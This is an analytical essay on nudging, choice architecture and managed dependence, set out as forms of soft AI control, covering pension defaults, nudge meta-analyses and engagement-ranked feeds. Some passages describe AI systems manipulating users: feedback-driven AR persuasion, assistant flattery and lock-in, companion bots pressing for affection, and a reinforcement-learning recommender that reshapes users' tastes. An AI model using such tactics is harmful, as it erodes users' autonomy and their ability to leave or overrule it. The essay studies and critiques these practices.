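# Nudging, choice architecture and managed dependence as soft AI control

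## What nudging is and how it could become a form of control

Nudging is a way of influencing people's choices by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Governments soon adopted the idea, and Britain created a "Behavioural Insights Team" to apply it. Standard examples include reminders, warning labels and automatic enrolment in a savings plan. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that ranks news, answers questions or fills in forms also determines how options are presented. It can present them differently to each of millions of people at once, and change the presentation from one minute to the next. Thaler and Sunstein had little reason to consider such a system in 2008, but their theory provides most of the terms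 for judging one.

### The cafeteria

Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism*, imagined the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what her customers take. The longer companion article, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003), gives her four options. She could put first whatever she thinks would leave customers best off, arrange the dishes at random, put first whatever would make people as obese as possible, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. Thaler (2008), in a talk also titled *Libertarian Paternalism*, added that she could feature the products of the suppliers who pay her the largest bribes. Giving customers what they would choose on their own is difficult, though it sounds modest, because if the order of the dishes changes what they take, they may have no prior preference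 for her to copy.

*Choice architecture* is how options are arranged and presented to the person choosing, and whoever arranges them is the *choice architect*. A *nudge* is a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or changing their cost much, such as fruit placed at eye level. A *default* is what happens if a person does nothing. Thaler's example is the screen saver, which comes on after an interval that the manufacturer chose and most owners never change.

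*Libertarian paternalism* is Thaler and Sunstein's view that steering people for their own good is legitimate if they stay free to choose otherwise. A cafeteria director who puts fruit ahead of cake to improve her customers' lives is a paternalist, but a libertarian one because they can still choose the cake. Thaler's ideal was "one-click paternalism", in which opting out takes a single click.

Writers disagree about whether a nudge must be intentional. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging*, reserve "nudge" for deliberate interventions and use "choice architecture" for the surrounding context. The looser usage, which counts any feature that steers people, is safer for AI because a ranking formula may push people towards an outcome that nobody at the company chose.

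### Better off by whose standard

In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted to measure "better off" as objectively as possible. By the time of the book they had adopted the *"as judged by themselves" test*, under which a nudge should make people better off by their own standards, not the architect's. Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, compares this to a satellite navigation device. The driver names the destination and the device picks the route, so it is paternalistic about means but not ends. He also gives the example of Edna, a professor who has long thought that joining her university's retirement plan would be a terrific idea but has never got around to it. When the university starts enrolling staff automatically, she does not opt out and is glad to be enrolled.

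Mary is a harder case because she would approve of whichever health plan her employer made the default. She would like a cheap plan with thin coverage and have no wish to switch, and the same would be true of an expensive plan with generous coverage. Sunstein concedes that in such cases the architect has to ask directly which plan would serve Mary's welfare, but he maintains that the test still rules out nudges that people dislike afterwards. He also raises a worry that a critic might have, citing the ending of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

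That concession matters more when the choice architect is an AI adviser. An insurance default is set once, and Mary's later contentment is a by-product. An AI that talks with her every day can try to shape how content she is. The test therefore gives less guidance the more power the architect has over what people come to want.

### Two premises

The case for nudging rests first on the claim that people err in predictable ways. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, lists several causes: weak self-control, too much weight on the present, inertia, unrealistic optimism, limited attention, and rules of thumb that lead people astray. Wording alone can also change a decision. Patients agree to a risky procedure far more often when told that 90 percent of those who have it are alive after five years than when told that 10 percent are dead, and doctors are swayed in the same way. Thaler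 and Sunstein also cite a study in which employees compared the likely retirement incomes from unlabelled investment portfolios, including their own and the median choice of their colleagues. Only 20 percent preferred their own to the median. Such findings are useful to a choice architect because the errors are regular, and she could do little with random ones.

The other premise is that options always have to be arranged in some way. A cafeteria has to put one dish first. An employer has to decide what happens when a new recruit never returns the pension form. Requiring everyone to choose is also a way of arranging the options, and many employees would rather not be forced to choose. Thaler compares this to designing a building, where the architect must put the doors somewhere. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that opposition to all paternalism is "a literal nonstarter".

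Some arrangement of choices is inevitable, but that doesn't justify any particular arrangement. In a passage that Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object that calculated shaping imposes one agent's will on another, even where the unshaped choice would have been just as flawed. Defenders can reply with what *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too* calls mere substitution, the argument that some food was always going to catch the eye and the director has only changed which. But a director who takes bribes could offer the same defence. Similarly, a company is right that some ranking of posts is inevitable, but it still has to justify the ranking it chose.

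Dung (2025) argues in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* that nudges change behaviour far less on average than early studies suggested.

### What a nudge is not

Moving the fruit to eye level differs from each of the other ways the director could try to get people to eat less cake. She could ban cake by taking it off the menu, or raise its price with a surcharge. She could put up a placard giving reasons to prefer fruit, which diners could read and reject. Or she could lie by printing a false calorie count on the label, and diners would then reason sensibly from a false belief.

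The line between nudges and other kinds of influence is less clear than the examples suggest. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff describe one scale that runs from reasoned persuasion through nudges to coercion, and another that runs from nudges to full taxes and rewards. They place a programme that pays teenage mothers a dollar for every day they are not pregnant somewhere along the second scale. At the persuasion end of the first, *Misconceptions about nudges* (Sunstein, 2018) counts navigation devices and reminders as nudges, although they mostly inform. *Are Health Nudges (Dis)Empowering?* objects that such a broad category lumps together techniques that use automatic thinking and those that engage deliberation. This is hard to avoid with a chatbot, because a single reply may inform, frame and recommend.

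A lie such as a false calorie count is hard to exclude from the definition of a nudge, because it removes no option and leaves the price unchanged. It does fail a further condition in the 2008 book, that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid", because people can't avoid a falsehood they don't know about. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* distinguishes two readings of that condition, one that resisting takes no special mental effort and another that it takes no special skill, such as knowing how the technique works. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff, following the philosopher Luc Bovens, add that people need to be able to spot the particular nudge in front of them, not just know that cafeterias use such techniques.

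### From influence to control

Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, uses ballistic trajectories and remote control to show that causing something differs from controlling it. A person who throws a stone causes it to land where it does but cannot correct its flight, whereas a drone pilot can steer the drone as it flies. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reviews definitions of control, including that of the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who took it to be the use of communication and feedback to regulate behaviour towards a goal. A thermostat controls a room's temperature in this sense. As a first pass, influence becomes control when the person or system exerting it can reliably get the intended outcome and can adjust when people resist.

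By that standard, the ordinary cafeteria director controls very little. She can raise the share of customers who take fruit, but she cannot ensure that any particular customer takes it. Suppose she installs cameras and sees that one customer, Tom, walks around the salads to reach the cake, so she moves the cake. He finds it, so she hands him a smaller plate, and the next day the cashier mentions his cholesterol. Each step alone could pass for a nudge, but together they come close to control of Tom's lunch, even though he could have bought the cake on any of those days.

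*AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes smart glasses whose sensors track the wearer's location and behaviour while software changes its tactics until the wearer does what the operator wants. This is an ordinary feedback controller, like a thermostat, except that it regulates a person's behaviour instead of a room's temperature. In one scene, the glasses generate a couple who chat within the wearer's earshot. The scene is hypothetical, not an experimental result.

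*Soft control* means reliably directing what people do through information, defaults, personalisation or reliance, while their options stay formally open. An AI system can use all four, and each works differently.

Curating information influences choices much as arranging food on a cafeteria counter does. If an assistant compares forty health plans and names three, the other thirty-seven are still available, but the user is unlikely to consider them. Defaults have more influence when the system can also act. An AI agent, which carries out tasks as well as giving advice, may draft a reply or renew a subscription unless the user objects. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final say over what an AI has produced does not by itself establish control over the resulting action. For example, a user can approve a draft without ever seeing the alternatives.

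Any fixed layout of options pushes some people against their own wishes, such as a diner who knows exactly what cake does to her and wants it anyway. Sunstein suggested fitting nudges to individuals to address this, but Barton and Grüne-Yanoff point out that doing so requires information some of those individuals would rather nobody held. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a slower danger, the "trust trap". An assistant that fits its user well earns her trust, trust leads to heavy use, and heavy use gives the assistant influence, which then holds her to the preferences it learned at the start. Flattery makes this worse by hiding any growing mismatch between those preferences and her current ones. She may still have an override button, but she has no signal that it is time to press it.

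Reliance makes it harder to say no. The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed in 1962 that a party gains power over others as they come to depend on what it holds, and loses power as they gain alternatives. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies the idea to assistants that remember. If users can't move their accumulated history of preferences and commitments to a rival service, they lose it when they leave. Institutions can get stuck in a similar way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation may keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Dependence can also be emotional. A participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of AI companions, recalled that after she greeted her companion in the morning, he would repeatedly ask whether she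 really loved him.

*Managed dependence* is reliance that a provider creates or maintains, so that it becomes hard to leave or overrule the provider. For example, a company might prevent users from transferring their history to another service. People also depend on glasses, but this isn't managed dependence because the optician has no hold over them. Managed dependence weakens the main safeguard in the theory of nudging, which is that a nudge must be easy to avoid. It makes avoidance harder even though every option remains available. An assistant could therefore meet the definition of a nudge when it is installed and no longer meet it three years later, with no change to its interface.

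*Autonomy* is governing one's own life by standards one has formed and can revise, which takes more than having options. In *On the ethics of public nudging*, Schubert (2015) says autonomy lies in how people form their preferences and follow through on them. He describes accepting a nudge as partly outsourcing self-government, which a busy person may have good reason to do. Dennett quotes Sam Harris's remark that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings, and adds that loving them includes protecting them from anyone who would pull them.

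Any system that steers people by these means raises the questions of where help becomes control and whether people would notice. Reliability and adjustment give a rough answer to the first question. They don't settle whether hidden influence is worse than open influence, or whether unchecked power wrongs people even when its holder is kind, an objection that *Power to Nudge* examines in the case of governments. On the second question, Sunstein grants that diners can see the fruit at the front of the counter without knowing that somebody put it there to steer them. Diners who all walk past the same counter can at least compare what they saw, but they can't do this when software arranges a different counter for each of them.

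## Automatic enrolment in pension plans: how strong a nudge is and whether it must be hidden

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account that workers pay into from each pay cheque, often with a matching contribution from the employer. New employees once had to fill in a form to join. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs them up at a preset contribution rate and in a preset fund, and they fill in a form only if they want to leave or change those settings. This is a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense because every option stays open and leaving takes little effort. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) lists Britain, Italy, New Zealand and Poland among the countries that have adopted automatic enrolment nationally. American law now requires it for most newly established 401(k) plans.

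Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees hired before and after the introduction of automatic enrolment. Participation among new recruits rose from 49 to 86 percent, a result that Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, still cite as a leading example of what nudges can do. A substantial fraction of those enrolled automatically also kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination few earlier recruits had chosen. The rise in participation might only show that many people, like Sunstein's Edna, had been meaning to join, but that less easily explains why so many kept the default rate and fund. The employer's choice of rate seems to have determined how much some of them saved.

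### How much of the saving lasts

The jump from 49 to 86 percent overstates how many more workers ended up with a pension, because many would have joined later anyway and the default mainly made them join sooner. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, charts participation among workers hired before automatic enrolment. About 25 percent were taking part after one month, about 55 percent after two months and about 80 percent after twenty.

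Choi and colleagues studied nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (under which employees' contribution rates rise over time unless they object) or both. The new rules applied only to people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the constant savings rate that would have produced the sum the employee actually kept. An estimate in the style of the early research, based on first-year contributions and an assumption that 85 percent of employees accept escalation, put the average gain at 2.6 percent of income. Measured by what employees actually kept, the gain was 0.6 percent, which is $300 a year instead of $1,300 for someone who earns $50,000.

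Part of the shortfall arose because employees who had to sign themselves up raised their contributions faster than those enrolled automatically, which narrowed the gap between the groups. Many employees also refused scheduled increases in their contributions. In a wider sample of 21 firms, only 43 percent accepted the first increase, and by the third date only 29 percent did. Others left their jobs before they had worked long enough to keep the employer's matching contributions. Leavers took 42 percent of their balances out in cash, and the loss was greater among the automatically enrolled because more of them left with small accounts.

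The sample of nine firms is small, and acceptance of escalation is higher, at around 60 percent, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Using Vanguard's figures raises the estimated combined gain from enrolment and escalation from 0.8 to 1.1 percent of income. David Laibson, who also worked on the earlier, more hopeful research, told the trade publication PLANSPONSOR that the automatic features are "a net positive for our workers" but are not producing long-run wealth. Munnell reads the evidence the same way in *How Much Does 401(k) Auto-Enrollment Help Workers Save for Retirement?* and adds that the features do little harm.

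If control means reliably getting the intended outcome and adjusting when people resist, a pension default gives an employer a good deal of control over whether recruits join the plan, and most do, but very little over whether they are richer at 65. Workers have decades in which to opt out, change jobs or spend the money, and a fixed default does not respond to any of that. Choi and colleagues suggest letting a high contribution rate follow a worker to her next job and making savings from earlier jobs harder to withdraw. Both would make the policy more effective, but restricting withdrawals would not be a nudge, because it would take away an option that workers now use heavily.

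In Britain, opt-outs did not rise significantly as the minimum default contribution went from 2 to 5 to 8 percent of income. But the default was not the only influence, because workers also had a financial incentive to stay enrolled. Those who opted out lost an employer's contribution that had grown from 1 to 3 percent.

### Why people stay with a default

Inertia is the simplest explanation. Leaving a plan means finding the form, understanding it and sending it back, and people put this off. Putting it off can be reasonable. Choi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane in which any change costs a worker the equivalent of $250. Because people change jobs often and employers' matching contributions take two years to become fully theirs, a new recruit in the model loses little by waiting. The model reproduces the facts that workers enrolled by their employer tend to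 stay in the plan, while the others join slowly but do join in the end.

A default can also look like advice. Madrian and Shea concluded that some employees took the preset rate and fund as a recommendation about how to invest. A new employee who knows nothing about funds may reasonably assume that someone at the company does and chose the default with care. If the company instead picked a low rate only to avoid complaints, she is mistaken to treat it as advice.

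The default also sets the reference point from which people judge gains and losses, and losses weigh more heavily. A recruit already in the plan sees leaving as giving up a pension, while one outside it sees joining as a cut in take-home pay. Both face the same two outcomes but may still choose differently, each in line with how the choice feels to her. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) lists further mechanisms with experimental support, including that people take the default as a sign of what most others do.

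The explanations call for different remedies. An employer could reduce inertia with Thaler's single click, and could correct any false impression that the default is advice by explaining how it chose the number. Neither step would do much about the reference point, because the recruit has to start either inside the plan or outside it. Requiring her to choose before her first pay cheque would avoid this problem.

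### How strong nudges are in general

Most nudges are weaker than a pension default, though researchers disagree about how much weaker. To compare nudges that change different things, such as calories, electricity use or pension forms, they convert each result to a common measure called Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between the average outcomes with and without the nudge, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals ordinarily differ. If smaller plates cut the average lunch by 50 calories and the standard deviation of lunches is 200 calories, *d* is 0.25. Researchers can also convert yes-or-no outcomes, using the odds. A nudge with a *d* of 0.43 would raise a behaviour from 50 percent of people to about 69 percent. By the same conversion, the pension default's jump from 49 to 86 percent is a *d* of about 1.0.

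In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants. They first reported an average effect size (*d*) of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had an effect size of 0.62, the largest of the nine techniques they compared. Results varied so much that they expected about 15 percent of nudges to backfire.

An average like this can be too high because journals prefer positive results, so a trial in which the nudge failed may never be published. Small studies can reveal the problem because chance scatters their results widely. If nearly all the published ones are positive, some negative ones are probably missing. Mertens and colleagues saw this pattern and called it moderate, but Maier, Bartoš and colleagues called it severe in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). They combined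 several statistical models of how results go missing and got an average effect of 0.04, enough to raise the share of people who do something from 50 percent to about 52.

Maier and colleagues found evidence that nudges that give people information have no effect on average, but they called the evidence undecided for nudges that change the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults. Their estimate for that group was 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. Their title omits this distinction, so it is easy to misread as a finding that nudges do nothing. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, got averages between −0.01 and 0.08 from three other corrections, and they named defaults as an exception to their pessimism.

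Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #1* that neither 0.43 nor 0.04 means much. They looked up the studies behind some of the most extreme results. The largest effect on food choice, a *d* of 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta on some days, and customers ate more of it. Barbara Rolls, who helped run the study, told them that "there was no nudge". The largest effect of a reminder came from text messages telling teenagers to go to bed. The messages had no effect across the whole group of 46, but the pooled data included only the 20 white teenagers, for whom they had seemed to work. Simmons and colleagues think that nobody planning a new reminder should consult an average of such results. Maier and colleagues' estimate for finance also implies that all nudges about money have an effect of exactly zero, which Simmons and colleagues find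 implausible because that category includes defaults for car insurance.

*What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a 2026 reassessment by Replication Index, attributes the near-zero average to the correction models' assumption that the true effects of nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. Most published effects are small and positive, with a long tail of larger ones, which looks like the right half of a bell centred near zero. The models therefore add a left half of harmful nudges that researchers never published. But perhaps most nudges do a little good and a few do a lot, in which case there is no missing half. The published data can't show which account is right. Dung similarly warns that a false assumption about publication bias will produce a false estimate.

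Replication Index then sets the negative results aside and estimates an average of 0.37 for the positive ones after correction, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. This is good evidence that the successes were not all flukes, but it is less useful to a choice architect, who doesn't know beforehand whether her nudge will succeed. The positive results in any widely spread set of effects have a positive average, even if the whole set averages zero.

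Averaging studies of a single kind of nudge avoids some of the problems of mixing unlike interventions, but some kinds still show no clear effect. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covers 89 studies of messages that tell people about others' health behaviour. The small average effect disappeared after correction. In *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) combined 269 earlier meta-analyses, which covered financial incentives and training as well as nudges. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction for publication bias. They point out that even an effect of that size can matter when it reaches a whole population for a long time.

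The evidence on how long nudges keep working is thinner. Mehic (2026), in *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?*, found that nudges towards greener behaviour had significant effects for up to 60 days, but that results were more variable after that.

The dispute over the average effect of nudges therefore leaves the evidence on pension defaults roughly unchanged. No one in the dispute denies that defaults can change what people sign up for, and the strongest doubts are about messages and reminders. The strength of defaults is not evidence that a poster or a text message will also have a strong effect.

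### Whether a default has to be hidden

Bovens wrote in 2009 that nudges of this kind "work best in the dark". Students who learn that the cafeteria has rearranged the food to improve their diet may look for the cake instead. If he is right, the more honest choice architects are about a nudge, the less effective it will be.

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea on advance directives, in which people say what treatment they would want if they were dying and unable to speak. Alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times* filled in a hypothetical directive. Some forms had boxes already ticked in favour of prolonging life, and others had boxes ticked in favour of comfort. Half the participants learned about the defaults before they filled in the form, and half only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with no boxes ticked.

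Among people who were not warned about the default beforehand, 46.9 percent of treatment choices favoured comfort when comfort was the default, compared with 30.2 percent when the default was prolonging life, a gap of 17 points. Among those who were warned first, the gap was 10 points. The effect carried over to the blank second form, where people who had only just learned of the default still differed by 11 points depending on which version they had seen first.

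Loewenstein and colleagues concluded that disclosure weakens a nudge only slightly. That understates the difference, since the gap was more than two-fifths smaller among people who were warned. However, the warning was unusually thorough. It told people that other participants had the opposite default, so nobody had reason to take the ticked boxes as advice or as a sign of what most people want. Something other than implied endorsement must have produced the remaining 10-point gap.

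In the same experiment, the default had no effect on participants' choice of overall goal. More than three-quarters chose comfort, whichever form they had and whatever they knew about it. They had a firm view on that question, but perhaps not on feeding tubes or dialysis. Patients in an earlier study of real directives did follow the default on overall goals. Loewenstein and colleagues attribute the difference to their own participants being better educated and surer of what they wanted. *Emotion Beyond Bias* similarly concludes from other research that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, and that knowing about the nudge makes no difference.

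Later experiments mostly agree that disclosure does not weaken a default. Bruns and colleagues pooled 23 publications with nearly 16,000 participants and found that disclosed nudges worked slightly better than hidden ones, by 0.12 on a scale similar to *d*. This advantage is doubtful, because two corrections for publication bias removed it (a third enlarged it) and it did not appear in the experiments that included a group without any nudge. Still, the pooled results showed no sign of the loss that Bovens had predicted. In 2023, Sunstein and Patrik Michaelsen wrote that Bovens's conjecture "has been falsified", at least for defaults.

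A year later, Michaelsen was more guarded in *Transparency and nudging* (2024). His strongest point is that many participants never took in the disclosure. In several studies, about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. Some people also notice a default without being told, as 71 percent of students did in one experiment. If the "hidden" and "disclosed" groups knew much the same, we would expect them to behave alike.

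He also doubts that the experiments isolate the effect of knowing about the nudge. A disclosure can itself steer people, and in one study its wording had a larger effect than the default it described. The most common task is to agree to answer extra survey questions without pay, so the researcher who sets the default usually benefits from it too. A participant who depends on the researcher's approval may read "we have preselected this option" as a request. The stakes are also low, often no more than a small bonus, and Bruns and colleagues counted only two field studies among the 23 publications. None of the participants learned that an employer had set the share of their pay going into their pension.

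Some experiments are exceptions to the general finding and suggest when disclosure might matter. In one, disclosure cut the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 percent. In another, about fitting out a flat, it made people less likely to accept preselected luxury extras, but no less likely to accept preselected environmentally friendly ones. Michaelsen guesses that whether people go along with a disclosed nudge depends on whether it suits their values. He also reports that some participants thought worse of the choice architect when they learned of the default only after choosing, but generally not when they were told in advance. An employer who hides a default may therefore gain no extra enrolments and risks losing trust.

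Sunstein can fairly conclude that a default does not depend on deceit. In *Nudge*, he and Thaler had already adopted the philosopher John Rawls's "publicity principle", which rules out any policy that a government could not or would not defend in public. But the experiments also give reason to doubt that disclosure protects people, because if they still follow a default they know about, telling them has not freed them from its influence. The same doubt applies when a chatbot's maker discloses that its product leans one way.

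### Who knows what people want

Telling employees about the default does not answer critics who object to the steering itself. In *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), Hausman and Welch distinguish persuading people from shaping their choices. An employer who explains the matching contribution gives a recruit a reason she can weigh and reject, but one who counts on her not returning a form can enrol her without giving a reason. Her decision then reflects the employer's tactics as well as her own view of the plan. Hausman and Welch argue that she has less control over her deliberation, even though she can leave whenever she likes.

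Besides pointing out that some default is unavoidable, Sunstein has two replies. In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), he calls an influence manipulative when it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection, and he argues that an openly announced default with an easy exit need not be manipulative in this sense. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015), he argues that people have limited time and often want somebody else to handle a decision. Making a nurse study investment funds in the name of her autonomy overrides her own decision about where to direct her attention. This second reply is strong when people knowingly leave the matter to their employer. It is weaker for those who never noticed there was a decision to make, and we cannot distinguish the two groups in Madrian and Shea's data.

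The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman raised a different objection in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009). They argued that a planner who wants to correct people's mistakes would have to know what people truly prefer, how large each person's errors are, how those errors offset one another, and what people already do to correct themselves. The pension research supports them on the last point. Early estimates of the gain from automatic enrolment were too high partly because they overlooked how quickly employees who weren't automatically enrolled would raise their contributions on their own. Rizzo and Whitman would add that saving more doesn't benefit everyone. A new employee with expensive credit card debt, which her employer can't see, may do better to pay that off first.

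Robert Sugden goes further in *Why Incoherent Preferences Do Not Justify Paternalism* (2008) and doubts that people always have "true" preferences to know. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. Thaler and Sunstein look for what she would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Sugden sees no reason to think that such an ideal chooser exists inside her, or that this chooser would always pick the same dessert. Psychology shows that the customer's choices depend on the setting, but it does not follow that one of them was a mistake. He would rather have institutions widen people's opportunities and let people use them as they like, consistently or not.

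Sunstein answers that many cases are easier than this. Edna wanted to join before anyone enrolled her, and plenty of people say they have trouble with self-control and would welcome help. In *Do People Really Want to Be Nudged towards Healthy Lifestyles?* (2017), Sugden doubts that such statements show a desire to be nudged. Someone who regrets her weight at breakfast and enjoys cake at lunch has not thereby asked the cafeteria to steer her away from the cake.

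In 2003, Sunstein and Thaler suggested three rules for harder cases, where the choice architect doesn't know what is best. The architect can pick what most people would choose if they had to choose explicitly, require everyone to choose, or pick the default from which the fewest people opt out. The first rule fairly clearly favours enrolment, since about four in five workers joined within twenty months when left to themselves. But counting opt-outs can mislead, because a low rate may reflect inertia rather than a good default. Inertia alone could have kept Madrian and Shea's employees at the preset contribution rate and in the preset fund.

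The objection about knowledge is therefore weaker against enrolling people by default than against setting how much they save and in which fund. The right amount and fund differ from one worker to the next, but a single default gives everyone the same ones. Sunstein has since proposed AI advisers that would work out the right choices for each person.

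## Ranked social media feeds: steering by choosing what people see

A social media feed, the stream of posts that appears when someone opens an app such as Facebook, differs from user to user and changes with every refresh, whereas a pension default is the same for every new employee and can stay the same for years. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that most large platforms order the feed mainly by how likely the user is to react to each post. The industry calls these reactions "engagement", and they include clicks, likes, comments and time spent looking.

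### How a feed ranks posts

X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published code and a description of its "For You" feed. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), X's owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks, so the details may change.

When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts she follows, and the rest are posts from across the platform that fit her past behaviour. Filters remove posts that are too old, that she has already seen or that come from accounts she has blocked. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes a typical platform as cutting potentially millions of items to about 500 at this stage.

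A model then estimates how likely she is to do each of 15 things with each remaining post, such as like it, reply to it, pause on it or block its author. It bases these estimates on her history of reactions. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × probability of the reaction)

As an invented example, suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A user has a 10 percent chance of liking one post, a 2 percent chance of replying to it and a 0.1 percent chance of blocking its author, so the post scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.25. She has a 20 percent chance of liking another post, a 0.2 percent chance of replying and no chance of blocking, so it scores 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22. The first post ranks higher although she is half as likely to like it. If a reply had a weight of 5 instead, the scores would be 0.15 and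 0.21, and the order would reverse. By changing this one weight, the company can show her more posts that people argue with and fewer that they enjoy.

The software makes some adjustments, such as limiting how many posts come from one author, and then shows her the posts with the highest scores. It adds her reactions to her history and uses them in its next predictions.

The choice of which reactions to count also matters. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* found that an earlier version of the code did not seem to predict whether a user would pause over a post. The commentary describes this as a good thing, because people pause over trashy content they would never choose to share. X now includes pausing among its 15 predictions. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who wrote in 2018 that people engage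 more with posts that come close to breaking the rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". A feed that ranks by engagement can therefore predict behaviour accurately and still fail the "as judged by themselves" test.

### From nudge to hypernudge

A ranked feed formally leaves every option open. Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, cite a report that Facebook showed the average user about 300 of the roughly 1,500 posts available each day. Users could still find the other 1,200 by visiting the pages of the people who wrote them, but few would do this because they would have to know what to look for. Platforms also offer controls such as "see less like this", but Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use them.

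The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word *hypernudge* for a nudge that software personalises using data and continuously updates. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) compares a speed hump with Google Maps. A driver can ignore either. The hump is fixed and slows ambulances as much as speeding cars, whereas Google Maps works out a new route as soon as the driver leaves the old one.

Yeung describes three ways in which data keep such a nudge up to date. The software adjusts what a person sees in response to her own behaviour and to trends across the whole population. The data also go back to the company, which can store them and use them for other purposes. Scale adds to the company's power, because a single change at Facebook can affect millions of people at once, while a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time. Yeung mentions an experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000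 users to see whether emotions spread from one person to another. The experiment caused a public outcry when it came to light.

Personalisation avoids a fault of the pension default, which treats every worker alike, but it also adds the feedback that ordinary nudges lack. The cafeteria director was hypernudging Tom manually when she watched him and moved the cake in response.

Satellite navigation is Sunstein's model of a nudge that respects people's own ends, which makes Google Maps an awkward example for critics of nudging. A driver chooses her own destination, but the company behind a feed chooses the goal for the user, usually more engagement, and its software looks for posts that will achieve it. Sunstein's defence of satellite navigation therefore doesn't extend to feeds, even though both adjust in much the same way. Yeung argues that telling people about such systems and asking for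 their consent does not make the systems legitimate. A user may agree to a personalised feed, but she can't know then what it will show her a year later.

### Who answers for the software's choices

Software decides which post a particular Facebook user sees first, and no employee could do so in the time the app takes to load. Mills and Sætra argue that this makes the software the choice architect. In their account, a choice architect's basic task is to select what to steer people towards and which technique to use, such as a default or a message about what others do, based on what she predicts will best serve a given objective. Once someone has specified the objective and the possible designs, software can make these selections.

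They measure success by "potency", the share of people who choose what the architect wants them to choose. Potency doesn't measure whether those people are better off, so a vendor's software could be highly potent at selling things that customers don't enjoy.

Mills and Sætra hold the people who design, introduce and control the software responsible for what it does, and reject some writers' conclusion that humans cannot bear full responsibility for complex machines. Their view is convincing for a feed's objective and weights, because somebody chose them. It is less obvious for effects that nobody foresaw. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* uses Facebook's history to show how little control engineers have over the outcome, since users change their behaviour to suit whatever the ranking rewards. But the company can still measure the effects of its feed, and change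 the feed if they are bad. Somebody is also responsible for the choice to measure only engagement, if that is all the company measures.

### How a feed can change tastes without anyone intending it

Consider two hypothetical feeds. Feed N keeps a user for 10 minutes a day and doesn't change her tastes. Feed O keeps her for 8 minutes a day in the first week, but it gradually changes what she likes, and from the second week she spends 14 minutes a day on it. After one week, Feed N has the higher total, 70 minutes to 56. Feed O overtakes it on day 11 and is ahead by 350 minutes to 280 after four weeks.

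Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms typically test a new feature for one to two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A company that tested these feeds for one week would keep N, but after two weeks it would keep O, which by then leads by 154 minutes to 140. It would have chosen a feed that changes its users' tastes, but its staff might never know because the test records only minutes.

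Software can also find something like Feed O by itself. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns which of them bring the most reward over time. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a program this way to recommend 30 political articles in a row to simulated users, and rewarded it for every click. The articles came from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Based on some studies of real social media users, the simulated users were designed to become keener on their own side whenever they received an article from the other side.

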